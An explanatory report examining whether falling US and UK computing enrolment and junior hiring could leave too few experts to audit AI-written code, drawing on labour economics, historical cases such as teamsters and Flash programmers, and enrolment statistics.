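# Whether fewer people entering software careers weakens society's ability to audit AI-written code

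## What auditing AI-written code involves and why entry into the profession might matter

A code audit is an examination of a program by someone responsible for judging whether it is correct, secure and fit for its purpose. Programmers have long audited one another's work, and most learned how by writing programs and having more experienced colleagues correct them. AI systems now write much of the world's new code. In the United States, fewer students are enrolling in computer science and companies are hiring fewer junior programmers. Some engineers and researchers fear that society will come to depend on AI-written software while too few people can tell whether it works. How serious that would be depends first on what an auditor must be able to do.

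### From prompt to release

Suppose a company wants its customers to see their invoices on its website. A developer gives the job to a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files, run programs and correct its own errors. The request reads: "Let customers open an invoice by its number. Refuse visitors who are not logged in." The agent writes a short function in the language Python:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
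    if not user.is_logged_in:
        raise Forbidden()
    return database.find_invoice(invoice_id)
```

The agent also writes two automated tests, small programs that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the result with the expected one. In one test, a customer, Alice, logs in and requests her own invoice, and the function returns it. In the other, a visitor who has not logged in requests the same invoice, and the function refuses. Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the function, but it is still wrong because any customer who logs in can read every other customer's invoices by changing the number.

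The tests don't include a case in which Bob asks for Alice's invoice. The agent wrote the code and the tests from the same interpretation of the request, so passing the tests confirms only that the two agree. To learn more from the tests, a person has to notice which cases they leave out.

The next step is static analysis, in which a tool inspects the program's text without running it. Such tools catch misspelled names, values of the wrong type and database queries that contain a visitor's raw input. This function has none of those faults. A conventional analyser could flag the fault it does have only if someone had given it the rule that invoices belong to particular customers. The person reading the tool's output has to separate real warnings from false alarms and know what kinds of fault the tool cannot detect.

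Code review is the routine reading of a proposed change before developers merge it into the project. A good reviewer would ask where the program checks who owns the invoice. The answer may lie in another file. Perhaps every older part of the site checked ownership before calling the database, so nobody built the check into the database function. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes this type of failure, in which a change satisfies the prompt and even the local tests but breaks a system-wide requirement.

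Even the obvious repair could be a mistake. If the function requires the user to own the invoice, it could lock out an accountant at a parent company who pays the bills of three subsidiaries under an arrangement made years ago. The company could have written that arrangement down, but it is harder to write down a reviewer's suspicion that such a simple permission rule must have exceptions, or their sense of which colleague to ask. This is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and others learn mainly by working alongside them.

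AI agents do some of this reading too. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, some with human reviewers and some with agents. When people reviewed code written by people, the conversation led to related code changes more often than when an agent was involved. Human comments may have been more useful, or programmers may just have taken them more seriously.

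In a security audit, a specialist examines the system as an attacker would. For example, she might log in as one customer and request the next invoice number to see whether the system shows her another customer's invoice. The test takes a minute, but it takes experience to know to try it and to trace who can access what across a large program. Such audits are expensive, and most changes are released without one.

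Formal verification is the most exacting check. It is a computer-checked mathematical proof that code meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. Tests cover the inputs that somebody thought of, while a proof covers all of them. But a proof is only as good as the specification behind it. Suppose the developer turns the original request into this one:

- for every user *u* and invoice number *n*: if *u* is logged in, the function returns invoice *n*; otherwise it refuses.

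The faulty function meets that specification, and a proof checker would accept it. Now suppose the developer writes a different one:

- for every user *u* and invoice number *n*: the function returns invoice *n* only if *u* owns it or manages the account of its owner.

No proof can succeed, because the function breaks the rule. Whoever wrote the specification needed the knowledge that a reviewer would have brought to the code. In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Farrag (2026) goes further, arguing from a review of 67 sources that the quality of the specification, rather than the capability of the AI model, now limits how dependable AI-assisted software can be. Farrag tested the idea only in a four-month pilot with three teams, so the argument rests mainly on the literature.

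### How much code AI writes

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the filing, which Montoro described in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Between July and September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Claude's share of the code merged into the company's production systems rose from below 10% in February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026, as iMasters reported in *Anthropic admite* (2026).

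Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a bundle of changes. It also did not disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits. Forty-five times as much code therefore does not imply forty-five times as much useful software, but someone or something still has to check all of it.

A leading AI laboratory is a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Anthropic sells the tool in question, says it is among the tool's heaviest users, and has little old code to maintain because it started in 2021. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In early April 2026, it found traces of coding agents in about 72% of projects started since the end of August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. A bank with forty-year-old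 payment software is more like the older projects. Google is closer to Anthropic, since AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

The best figures for programmers in general come from JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of over 15,000 professional developers conducted between May and July 2026. On average, they attributed about 47% of their code to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help and 27% to themselves without any. (The averages add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges.) Developers who work mainly in C and C++, the languages of much operating-system and device software, wrote 38% by hand. About a quarter of senior developers generated more than 80% of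 their code with agents, a larger share than among juniors.

Other measures are lower. DX, which collects data on engineering teams, asked developers at more than 500 organisations what share of their merged code AI had written, and the average for the first quarter of 2026 was about 30%. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions and put the share in the United States at 29%. Utrecht University, where Daniotti works, dates that result to the end of 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

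Counting the marks that agents leave in a project's history is less reliable. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) identified 850,157 saved changes by Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. Searching only for its official account would have found 3.3% of them. Nobody has measured how much code AI writes across the whole industry. A reasonable estimate for the first half of 2026 is between a third and a half of professional code, and the share is rising.

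### Experts, their depth and the volume of code

Audit capacity is the amount of code that people and tools together can audit to a given standard in a given time. It depends partly on the expert stock, which is the number of working people skilled enough to audit difficult code without help, and on how skilled those people are. Ten reviewers are no better than one if all of them would miss the flaw in the invoice function. Whether that capacity is enough depends on how much code is waiting to be audited.

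The number of experts changes much more slowly than entry, the yearly flow of people who begin to train or work as programmers. In a hypothetical country with 3,000 experts, each needs ten years to reach that level and then works for thirty, so 100 retire each year and 100 new experts replace them. If entry permanently falls by a fifth, the number of experts stays the same for ten years. It then falls by 20 a year, reaching 2,800 twenty years after the drop in entry and levelling off at 2,400 after forty. If shallower training also halves the proportion of entrants who become experts, only 40 people qualify each year and the number of experts eventually falls to 1,200.

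The volume of code to review can jump within months. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that had adopted AI coding tools with those that had not yet. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests (the bundles of changes that developers submit for review) by 23%. Reviews then took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Finished work did not rise measurably, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Farrag cites activity records from over 10,000 developers that show a similar pattern, with 98% more merged pull requests, 91% more review time and no improvement in delivery.

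Audit capacity is already tight in many firms because of the volume of code to review. Falling entry cannot be the cause, since students who stayed away from the field in 2025 would not have been expert reviewers by 2026. If a shortage of experts develops, it would add to the existing backlog in the 2030s.

### The claim in four links

The worry about entry is a chain of four separate claims, and each can fail for its own reasons.

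1. Expected automation reduces entry. Students who think AI will do the programming choose other subjects, and companies that think so hire fewer beginners. This fails if the decline has another cause, such as higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom.
2. Reduced entry later shrinks the expert stock. This fails if the people who stay away would seldom have become experts, or if experienced programmers postpone retirement.
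3. Those who do enter learn less, because AI does the practice work. The usual word is deskilling: the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that exercised it. This fails if beginners learn as much by directing and questioning an AI as they did by writing code themselves.
4. Audits need such experts, and machines cannot replace them. This fails if AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs come to find what a human expert would have found.

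Of these links, only the need for human experts is essential to the worry. If machines could replace them, the profession could shrink without harming auditing. The worry could hold without the other links. Deskilling could reduce the number of experts even if computing courses were full, and if entry is falling for reasons unrelated to AI, the number of experts may still shrink, though the remedy would be different.

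People who accept the claim argue that companies used to produce experts as a side effect of hiring beginners to write code they needed, because the beginners learned by writing it to their seniors' standards. Once an agent writes that code more cheaply, training a beginner is purely a cost, and a rival can hire the trained person away. Each firm therefore has reason to leave training to others, which Farrag calls the skill pipeline problem. Rohde adds that the damage is hidden at first. Managers see plausible output, conclude that AI has replaced the underlying ability and hold back on hiring, while the burden of checking grows and tacit knowledge leaves with the people who had it. In this account, by the time a serious failure exposes the gap, closing it takes a decade of training, and the amount of code that nobody fully understands has multiplied.

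Sceptics can accept that entry is falling and still reject the conclusion that this weakens society's ability to audit AI-written code. A small minority has always done the difficult audits, and a smaller intake might mainly lose people who came for the salary. Today's mid-career experts will work for another twenty years or more. If auditors do become scarce, their pay will rise and draw people back, as it has in other technical fields. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents, which is hard to reconcile with a profession already in steep decline. The sceptics' main argument is that AI is improving faster than falling entry can reduce the supply of experts. Claude already takes part in code review and security audits at Anthropic, according to the company's filing. People who don't enrol in 2026 would have become fully skilled around 2036,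 and sceptics see little reason to assume that auditing will still depend on human experts by then.

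## Earlier workers and students who avoided skills they expected to lose value

A student who expects machines to audit code by 2036 has a good reason not to spend ten years learning to do it. If enough students think this way, there will be fewer human experts even if the forecast is wrong. Economists have studied how workers made similar choices in the past.

### Why a threatened job can pay more

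Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, model an occupation that everyone expects to decline at a date nobody knows. People in the model work for two periods, one when young and one when old, and choose an occupation at the start. Some dislike the threatened work more than others. A young person takes it up if

(*w*₁ − *θ*) + *δ*(E[*w*₂] − *θ*) > 0

where *w*₁ is pay today, E[*w*₂] is the pay the person expects on average in the second period, and *θ* is their dislike of the work, measured in money. The number *δ* is below 1 because people value later income less. The alternative job counts as zero.

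Workers expect future pay to equal current pay until they hear of the new machine. Employers still need as many workers as before, since the machine is not yet in use, but expected pay in the next period, E[*w*₂], falls because the machine might be in use by then. Some young people who would have entered the occupation now choose others. Employers compete for those who remain, and pay rises until it compensates the last willing entrant for the risk. Cavounidis and colleagues call this extra pay an obsolescence rent. When the machine arrives, demand for workers collapses and pay falls. Pay initially falls below its eventual level because the occupation still has many workers who joined earlier and cannot leave.

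The workforce also ages. If some people can change jobs when they are old, they need to consider only current pay, which is unusually good, while young people also have to consider future pay.

A small example shows how much age can matter. Suppose an office job pays $50,000 a year until retirement at 65. A threatened job pays more for now, but after each year there is a 5% chance that the machine arrives and pay drops to $30,000 permanently. Nobody can switch afterwards, and for simplicity a dollar in forty years is worth as much as a dollar today.

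| | 20-year-old | 50-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years left to work | 45 | 15 |
| Expected years before the machine arrives | 18.0 | 10.7 |
| Expected years after it arrives | 27.0 | 4.3 |
| Expected loss in those later years | $540,000 | $85,000 |
| Extra pay needed in each good year | $30,000 | $8,000 |

If the threatened job pays $60,000, the 50-year-old can expect to gain about $22,000 by taking it, while the 20-year-old can expect to lose $360,000.

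The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can switch occupations. If both workers could retrain and return to earning $50,000 after three years of low income, each would need only about $3,000 extra a year. In the full model, the rent disappears if everyone can change occupations freely. Fear of automation should therefore deter fewer future auditors if their skills are also useful in other work.

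### Horse teamsters and motor trucks

Teamsters drove the horse-drawn wagons that carried freight through American cities. By 1900 it was clear that motor trucks could be built, but in 1910 the country had only about 10,000. Nobody knew when trucks would become cheap enough, whether they would run on petrol or electricity, or when local governments would pay for better roads. The First World War ended this uncertainty, and by 1920 there were more than a million trucks. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore treat 1910 to 1919 as a period of "anticipatory dread" and the 1920s as the aftermath.

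The number of teamsters fell by 17% between 1910 and 1920, from about 422,000 to 351,000, and then halved to 178,000 by 1930. Researchers linked individual men's records from one census to the next to see who entered and left the trade. Men who were 20 in 1910 were only about 66% as likely to become teamsters within ten years as 20-year-olds had been a decade earlier. Those already in the trade were about 80% as likely to stay. The oldest men, however, became more likely to enter and to stay. Among general labourers, whose jobs trucks did not threaten in the same way, the changes varied much less with age.

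The older newcomers are the best evidence for the model. Any trade that stops recruiting will age, but there is no obvious reason for it to attract more men in their fifties.

The evidence on pay is weaker and comes from union wage scales in five cities. Teamsters' pay there rose 8.1% relative to similar trades between 1913–16 and 1919, then fell 19.8% in a year. The rise was only marginally distinguishable from chance, and wartime demand for haulage might explain part of it, although railway freight was roughly flat in those years. No comparable wage figures exist for 1901 to 1912, so nobody can check whether pay began to rise when the threat first appeared.

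In an earlier version of *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2023) also studied dressmakers and milliners (hat-makers), skilled women whose trade gave way to ready-made clothing. Their number grew from 409,000 in 1900 to 435,000 in 1910, but the share of employed 25-year-old women who worked in the trade fell from 8.6% to 5.0%. Among employed women over 55, it fell only from 5.3% to 4.8%. By 1920, 235,000 dressmakers and milliners were left. The number of working programmers could likewise keep growing for years after young people begin to avoid the field.

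The 2024 version adds a test on modern occupations. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to eliminate each of 702 occupations by 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues used American data from 2005 to 2019 to compare occupations that were still growing before the forecast came out. Over the 14 years, employment in an occupation with 100% risk fell about 27% relative to one with no risk, while its pay rose about 3%. If computers had already been taking over the work, pay should have fallen. The small rise suggests that workers were avoiding the high-risk occupations, and that employers managed with fewer of them without paying much more.

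### Truck drivers and self-driving cars

People may now be avoiding truck driving for the same reason. In *End of the Road?*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, Salman (2025) used licence records to study whether people turn away from trucking when driverless taxis appear. These taxis show how far the technology has come, though they do not compete with trucks.

Salman first studied California, where Waymo runs driverless taxis in parts of San Francisco and Los Angeles. After the taxis arrived in a zip code, the share of driving licences there that were for the heaviest trucks fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage points compared with other zip codes in the same county. This is a large effect, since the state average is 2.8%. Some of it may reflect other changes in the neighbourhoods Waymo chose.

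To get around that problem, Salman studied New York State, which had no driverless taxis at the time but whose residents had friends in places that did. Salman used data on Facebook friendships to measure how closely each zip code was tied to the parts of Phoenix and San Francisco where the taxis were running. Where those ties were one standard deviation stronger, the heavy-truck share of new licences was 0.23 percentage points lower, or about 9% of the average share. Among drivers aged 42 and under, it was 0.41 points lower. Licences for buses and smaller trucks showed no similar fall in the fullest analysis, and ties to comparable places without driverless taxis made no clear difference.

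Because Salman follows the same zip codes over time, lasting differences between them cannot explain the result. But the result could still be misleading if something not recorded in the data was turning people in the better-connected zip codes away from trucking in the same years. In a national survey that ends in 2021, the same increase in exposure was associated with a fall of only 1.2% in the share of workers who drive for a living. The remaining drivers worked about 12 minutes longer a week and earned slightly more. Salman's projection of 180,000 fewer drivers nationwide relies on the larger New York estimate, so it is best read as a rough upper figure.

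Cavounidis and colleagues also studied truckers and found a more complicated age pattern. Between 2005–06 and 2015–18, entry into truck driving fell sharply among men aged 30 to 45 and rose among most older men, compared with similar occupations. Men aged 30 and under showed no clear difference, although the model implies that they should have been the most reluctant to enter.

### Flash programmers

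The closest case to software auditing comes from programming. Flash was Adobe's set of tools for building games, animations and advertisements that ran on web pages. Even experienced programmers needed months or years to learn it well. On 29 April 2010 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, announced that the iPhone and iPad would not support it.

In *The Death of a Technical Skill*, Horton and Tambe (2020) followed the consequences on a large online freelance marketplace, where they could see applications, hours and hourly pay. They compared 1,397 freelancers who had worked with Flash to 1,342 who had not but had similar experience, earnings and job-search habits.

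The number of Flash jobs on the site fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015, but the number of applicants per job hardly changed and hourly pay did not fall. Supply shrank about as fast as demand because many freelancers had started to look for other work while Flash jobs were still plentiful, and fewer newcomers took Flash up. Among those who kept working with Flash, the average time spent on it rose from about 40 hours a month to nearly 60.

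The averages combine different outcomes for younger and older freelancers. Younger freelancers began asking for extra pay to take Flash jobs, and their wages rose modestly. Older freelancers did not ask for more, and both their wages and their hours fell.

In Horton and Tambe's explanation, a programmer gets two things from a job, a fee today and practice that will be worth something later. Jobs's announcement did not change the fee but removed much of the value of the practice, which matters most to someone with thirty years of work ahead. Experience with Flash still raised a freelancer's pay in other work by about two-thirds as much as experience in that other work did, which helps explain why people could leave so quickly.

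The same reasoning applies to a junior programmer who expects AI to take over auditing. Even at the same salary, the job is worth less to them, because employers may no longer want the expertise it builds. A company that wanted to train future auditors would have to offer more money to compensate, at a time when it has less use for juniors' code. In a summary of the published article, Horton and Tambe (2025) similarly tell managers that they cannot escape a labour shortage by sticking to older technologies, because workers avoid skills with a declining future unless the pay is substantially better.

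Flash's decline was fairly painless because clients needed fewer Flash programmers just as programmers were leaving. The amount of code to audit, however, is growing, so an equally quick retreat by young programmers would leave a shortage of auditors.

### Computing graduates and skills that date

Computing students have long accepted that part of what they learn will go out of date. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) measured how fast this happens by comparing American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. A skill counted as new if it was common in 2019 but had been absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007, and as obsolete if it was common in 2007 but had disappeared or become at least five times rarer by 2019.

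In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with under 20% in education and law. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

In most occupations, people earn more as they get older because they keep adding to what they know. In a fast-changing occupation, some of what they know also loses its value, so experience raises their pay less. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering have their largest pay advantage over other graduates when they start work, and it shrinks quickly. In *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, an earlier version of the research, Deming and Noray found that the return to applied degrees in science and technology falls by more than half in the first ten years.

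Many graduates respond by leaving the field, and the most able leave early. People who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to work in science and technology at age 24, but no more likely by 40. Some of today's mid-career experts will probably move to other work too, which weakens the argument from sceptics of the auditing worry that these experts have twenty or more working years left.

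An early pay advantage also makes students' decisions to enter computing sensitive to the job market for beginners. If the first years of a computing career are the best rewarded, a student who expects trouble finding a junior job stands to lose the career's most attractive years.

Auditing skills may, however, hold their value better than the average computing skill, although nobody has measured this. Deming and Noray traced about a third of the overall change in skills to requirements for specific software. A reviewer who knows to ask who owns an invoice can do so whatever programming language the code is in, and auditing may depend mostly on that kind of judgement.

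### Radiologists and a mistaken forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Surveys in Canada and Britain over the next few years found that AI made some medical students less inclined to choose radiology.

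The profession did not shrink. American hospitals kept filling their radiology training posts, called residencies, and in 2025 they were short of radiologists even though many had AI tools that helped to read scans. Had hospitals taken Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would have run out of newly qualified ones in the early 2020s. Reopening the programmes would not have helped much for years, because a residency in diagnostic radiology usually takes four years after a year of general hospital training.

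The forecast did so little harm partly because hospitals decide how many radiologists to train. If a discouraged student chooses surgery, another applicant can take the place. The most selective computing courses can also replace students who are put off, but courses with empty seats have no spare applicants. Nor can other applicants make up for the jobs lost when a company decides to stop hiring beginners.

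Hinton's mistake shows the risk of closing a training route because of a forecast. It is weaker evidence that today's forecasts about programming are wrong, because AI is far more capable in 2026 than it was in 2016 and already writes much of the code that programmers used to write.

### How far higher pay would protect auditing

Higher pay, the usual answer to fears of a shortage, did not restore the number of teamsters, and in the obsolescence model it cannot restore the old number of workers. It persuades some people to accept the risk that their skills will lose value, but it also makes each worker more expensive, so employers make do with fewer. This didn't matter much for freight in the end, because trucks took over the work. If employers make do with fewer auditors while the amount of code grows, more code goes out unchecked.

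If growing demand raised auditors' pay enough, the higher pay could still outweigh the fear and bring entry back to normal. The delay would still be a problem. In the hypothetical country from the previous section, 100 of 3,000 experts retire each year and new experts need ten years of training. Entry falls by a fifth, and nobody notices a shortage until the number of experts starts to drop in year ten. Even if pay then jumps and entry recovers at once, the new entrants will not be experts until year twenty. By then the country has 200 fewer experts, a loss of about 7%. If pay rises as soon as entry falls, the loss is smaller.

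Older workers could fill part of that gap faster. When young people avoided the freight trade, more teamsters near the end of their careers stayed on. If a fifth of the experts due to retire each year worked five years longer, the country would have 100 more experts at any time, half the number it had lost. Programmers who had moved into management or other fields might also return, though some of their knowledge would be out of date. Older beginners would help less than they did in the freight trade. A farm labourer of 50 could start driving a wagon, but someone who starts learning programming at 50 would be close to retirement by the time they could audit difficult code alone.

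Long training makes it harder to compensate young people for the risk that machines will take over their job. If that risk is 5% each year, the job has only about a 60% chance of still existing when a ten-year training ends. High salaries for today's experts are therefore a weak incentive for students. Paying students during their training, or teaching them skills that are also useful elsewhere, would do more.

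Higher pay also gives companies more reason to automate, as Salman points out about trucking. Automating code review solves the shortage of auditors if AI reviewers are as good as the experts they replace. But if companies wrongly believe they are, demand for human auditors still falls, and so does the pay meant to attract the next generation.

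## Enrolment figures for computer science

If fear of automation is keeping young people out of programming, the effect should appear early in college enrolment. The fullest American count comes from the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects student records from almost every college. Its Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, put the number of computing students in autumn 2026 at 12.4% below the previous year at four-year colleges, 12.3% below at two-year colleges and 10.4% below at graduate level. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%.

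The final count, due in January, could differ because only about 46% of institutions had sent in data by October (Palmer and Knott, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, 2026). Last year's revision was small, though. *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* reported a preliminary 7.7% decline in computing enrolment at four-year colleges for autumn 2025, and the final count showed an 8.1% decline.

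Computing enrolment has fallen for a second year, and the decline among undergraduates at four-year colleges is steeper than in the first. Those colleges had about 606,000 computing undergraduates in autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Graduate programmes had about 190,000 students, 14.0% fewer than in 2024. The undergraduate drop was the largest in a single year for any major since at least 2020, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. Together, the two declines imply that four-year colleges have lost about a fifth of their computing undergraduates since 2024, and graduate programmes nearly a quarter of their students.

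"Computing" in these figures also covers subjects such as information technology management. Enrolment in computer science itself fell faster. The number of students on four-year computer science degrees dropped by 11%, from 232,539 in 2024 to 206,442 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). That was still 39% more than the 148,886 enrolled in 2018.

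All these numbers count students in every year of study, so they usually change slowly. In a college with four equal year-groups, an entering class 20% smaller than the one that has just graduated reduces the total by only 5%. A 12.4% fall in one year would require an entering class about half the size of the one it replaced, unless students were also leaving partway through.

*Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (National Student Clearinghouse, 2026) reports that 85.0% of students who began a bachelor's degree in computer science in autumn 2024 were still in college a year later. That was the lowest rate among the ten largest fields, and engineering had the highest, at 93.1%. Other computer science students stay in college but change subject. Because both groups reduce enrolment in the field, measuring entry requires a separate count of new students.

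### Fewer new majors and record numbers of graduates

The Computing Research Association counts computer science students in its annual Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments. To make the years comparable, it tracked 83 departments that had reported every year since 2020. The number of new computer science majors in these departments fell by 12.9%, from 23,712 in 2024 to 20,664 in 2025, but was still 19% higher than in 2020. The same departments awarded a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees in computer science, 12.8% more than the year before.

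The number of computer science degrees can rise while the number of new students falls, because most 2025 graduates chose the subject around 2021, when demand was surging. If every student took four years, the large intake of 2024 would graduate in 2028. Degree numbers will probably start to fall sooner, since many colleges let students choose a major in their second year, about two years before they graduate. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 final-year computer science majors and 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch (2026). Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14%, according to Bensen's *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (2026).

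This delay affects when a shortage of auditors could begin. If students become experts ten years after enrolling, as in the hypothetical country described earlier, the record intakes of the early 2020s would do so between about 2031 and 2034, and the smaller intakes from 2035. The supply of new experts should therefore be unusually large in the years before 2035, provided that the graduates find programming jobs in which to learn.

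### College courses, school exams and British applicants

Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied course enrolment using data on more than 50 million course sections at 1,019 American colleges since 1996. In 2025–26, computer science's share of course enrolment fell for the first time in about two decades, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. Enrolment in computer science courses fell by about 4.6% at the average college.

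Computer science courses also attract biologists and economists who want to learn a little programming, few of whom would have become auditors. At Williams College in Massachusetts, computer science course enrolment fell from 881 in 2024 to 645 in 2026, and the department's chair told MarketWatch that introductory courses accounted for most of the drop. That fits the sceptics' view that most of the students no longer enrolling had only a passing interest, although future specialists start in the same courses.

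By contrast, fewer American high school pupils are taking the two Advanced Placement exams in computing, which can earn them college credit. Computer Science A, which requires pupils to write programs in Java, had 98,136 candidates in 2024 and, according to the College Board's *Student Score Distributions*, 93,217 in 2025. By 2026 the number was about 17% below its 2024 peak. Computer Science Principles, a broader introduction, had 175,174 candidates in 2025, almost the same as the year before, and by 2026 was about 7% below its 2024 level. Computer Science A, which involves more programming, shrank faster. Its candidates are only 16 or 17, however, and many take the exam to strengthen a college application rather than to become programmers.

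Britain is a useful comparison because American visa rules and student loans don't affect its students. British universities accepted 16,865 UK 18-year-olds onto computing degrees in 2025, according to BCS, the professional body for computing. That was 9% fewer than in 2024, while acceptances of 18-year-olds across all subjects rose by 3.5%. When older students are included, computing acceptances fell by only 3%, to 31,670, still the second-highest total on record.

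Computing applications fell again the next year. *Reading the Trends*, Smart's presentation for the admissions service UCAS, shows that computing courses had received 13,960 fewer applications by the main deadline in January 2026 than a year earlier, the largest fall of any subject group. Engineering and technology had the largest rise, with 33,640 more. As recently as 2023, 18-year-olds had made a record number of computing applications.

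### Figures that seem to conflict

News reports have given very different figures for the first year of the decline in American computer science enrolment, mostly because they count different groups of students.

| Source | Students counted | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National Student Clearinghouse | All computing undergraduates at four-year colleges | −8.1% |
| MarketWatch | Students on four-year computer science degrees only | −11% |
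| National Student Clearinghouse | Computing graduate students | −14.0% |
| Computing Research Association | New computer science majors in a fixed group of departments | −12.9% |
| The Next Web | Enrolments in computer science courses at the average college | −4.6% |

In a Computing Research Association survey, 62% of the 130 responding institutions reported a fall in computing enrolment, according to Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*. Another 19% reported no change and 13% an increase, according to Hakia's *Computer Science Enrollment Drops 15%*. IT Brew's *Computer science degrees may be losing their charm* (2026) misreported the result as a 62% fall in enrolment. The survey counts a department that lost three students the same as one that lost three hundred. Four-year colleges lost roughly 54,000 computing undergraduates in a year, whereas a 62% fall would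 have meant losing about 400,000.

A second error makes the decline look too small. Fortune (2026) reported that undergraduate computing enrolment fell 3.6% in autumn 2025. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) gives that figure only for colleges that mainly award two-year degrees but also offer some bachelor's degrees, and it was the smallest decline in any part of the system.

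The overview of the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports 1.2% more new bachelor's students than in 2024, which seems to contradict the 12.9% fall. The overview covers a larger set of 95 departments and includes computer engineering and information science. Those subjects cannot explain the difference by themselves, because computer science makes up about four-fifths of new majors in the survey. If new computer science majors had fallen by 12.9% across all 95 departments, new majors in the other subjects would have had to roughly triple in a year to produce the overall rise. Departments outside the fixed group must therefore have reported much better intakes than those inside it.

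The 12.9% figure is a poor guide to the whole country because most of the 83 departments are at large research universities, and not every department supplied every number. The Clearinghouse's final counts are more reliable because the colleges that report to it enrol 97% of American students. Those counts show that total undergraduate enrolment in computing is falling, and the Taulbee overview also reports this.

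### Visas, jobs and neighbouring subjects

Light lists five possible causes of the decline: the weak market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, poorer preparation in mathematics, demographic changes linked to immigration, and the rise of data science. He does not attribute the decline to AI. His data cannot separate the five causes, but other evidence helps narrow the list.

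Visas matter most for master's degrees, since some departments recruit more than half of their new master's students from abroad. In the Computing Research Association's fixed group, the number of computer science master's students fell by about 26% in 2025, to 26,367, while the number of new entrants fell by 10.3%. The association attributes the larger drop in the total to lower entry, the graduation of unusually big classes and visa problems. New limits on federal loans to graduate students may have added to the decline in 2026, but they came too late to explain the previous year's 14% fall.

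Visas explain little of the fall in undergraduate computing enrolment. In autumn 2025, computing enrolment at four-year colleges in the United States fell by 8.1%, while the number of international undergraduates in the country rose by 3.2%. A student who cannot get an American visa may also study computing in another country, so the loss of a possible auditor to the United States may not reduce the number worldwide.

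Some students have moved to related subjects. Data science and data analytics became separate categories in the federal classification in 2020 and had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, an average gain of about 16,000 a year. In 2025, computing lost about 54,000 undergraduates at four-year colleges and 31,000 graduate students. Unless these subjects grew far faster than their average that year, they could have absorbed only about a fifth of that loss.

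BCS breaks the British figures down by branch of computing. The number of UK students accepted onto degrees in computer science, software engineering, games and business computing fell by 2,470 between 2024 and 2025. The number accepted onto degrees in information technology, information systems, AI and other computing subjects rose by 1,430, offsetting more than half of the loss. AI degrees grew by 42%, but from a small base, so they added only 345 students, compared with 920 for information technology.

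When students choose a related subject over computer science, the effect on auditing depends on what that subject teaches. A data science student learns to program but may spend little time on operating systems or security. An engineering student may learn to check the software in a car or a pacemaker. Nobody has followed such students long enough to know how many could audit difficult code.

Limits on places also distort the figures. Computer science enrolment across the University of California (UC) fell by 6% in 2025, but California Magazine attributed the dip at Berkeley to limited places rather than weaker demand. GovTech's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s* reports that San Diego, the only UC campus with an AI major, was the exception to the decline.

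The remaining explanations are the job market and fear of AI, whose effects are hard to separate. A student who reads about layoffs at technology companies may conclude that AI caused them, whether or not it did. Mehran Sahami, who chairs computer science at Stanford, cited both AI and the layoffs when MarketWatch asked why enrolment in the major there had fallen by roughly 10%.

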